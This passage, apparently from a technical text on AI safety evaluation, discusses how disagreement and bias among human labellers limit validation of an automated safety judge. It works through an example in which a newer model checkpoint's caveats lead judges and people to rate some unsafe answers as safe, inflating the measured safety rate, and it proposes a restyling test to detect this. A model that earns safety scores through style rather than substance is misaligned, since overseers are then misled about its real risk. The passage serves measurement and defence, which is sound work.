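Disagreement among human labellers limits what a validation study can establish. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) compared a judge with six people, two of whom labelled each of 90 answers. The judge agreed with individual people 86.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71, and people agreed with each other about as well, so it is hard to tell whether a disagreement is the judge's mistake or the labeller's. Similar kappas also don't rule out a style bias, because the judge's mistakes could fall mostly on one style of answer while human mistakes are spread evenly.

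Random labelling mistakes usually shrink a real difference between checkpoints. They matter most when violations are rare. If 1% of answers are violations and labellers wrongly flag 2% of the safe ones, about two thirds of the labelled violations will be false alarms. Having several people label each answer and discuss disagreements can reduce these mistakes.

Calibration doesn't help much if the labellers share the judge's bias, such as a taste for long answers. Suppose the new checkpoint's caveats also persuade people to call 5 of its 20 unsafe answers safe. Its safety rate under the human labels is then 85% instead of 80%. PPI++ and a separate Rogan–Gladen correction both return 85% on average, and the false gain is now 5 points. More labels would make the estimate more precise without removing this error. Feng and colleagues note that a certificate of a model's safety is likewise relative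 to the human labels and includes any bias in them.

A developer can test for this by running the restyling test on people. One group labels the original answers, and another labels copies with the caveats removed. If the labels differ although the harmful content is the same, style is affecting the human labels too. In the experiment by Eiras and colleagues, human labels almost never changed when a model rewrote answers as lists, news reports or stories, which is encouraging for clear-cut cases. Borderline advice needs its own test because people disagree about it more, and caveats can make it safer.
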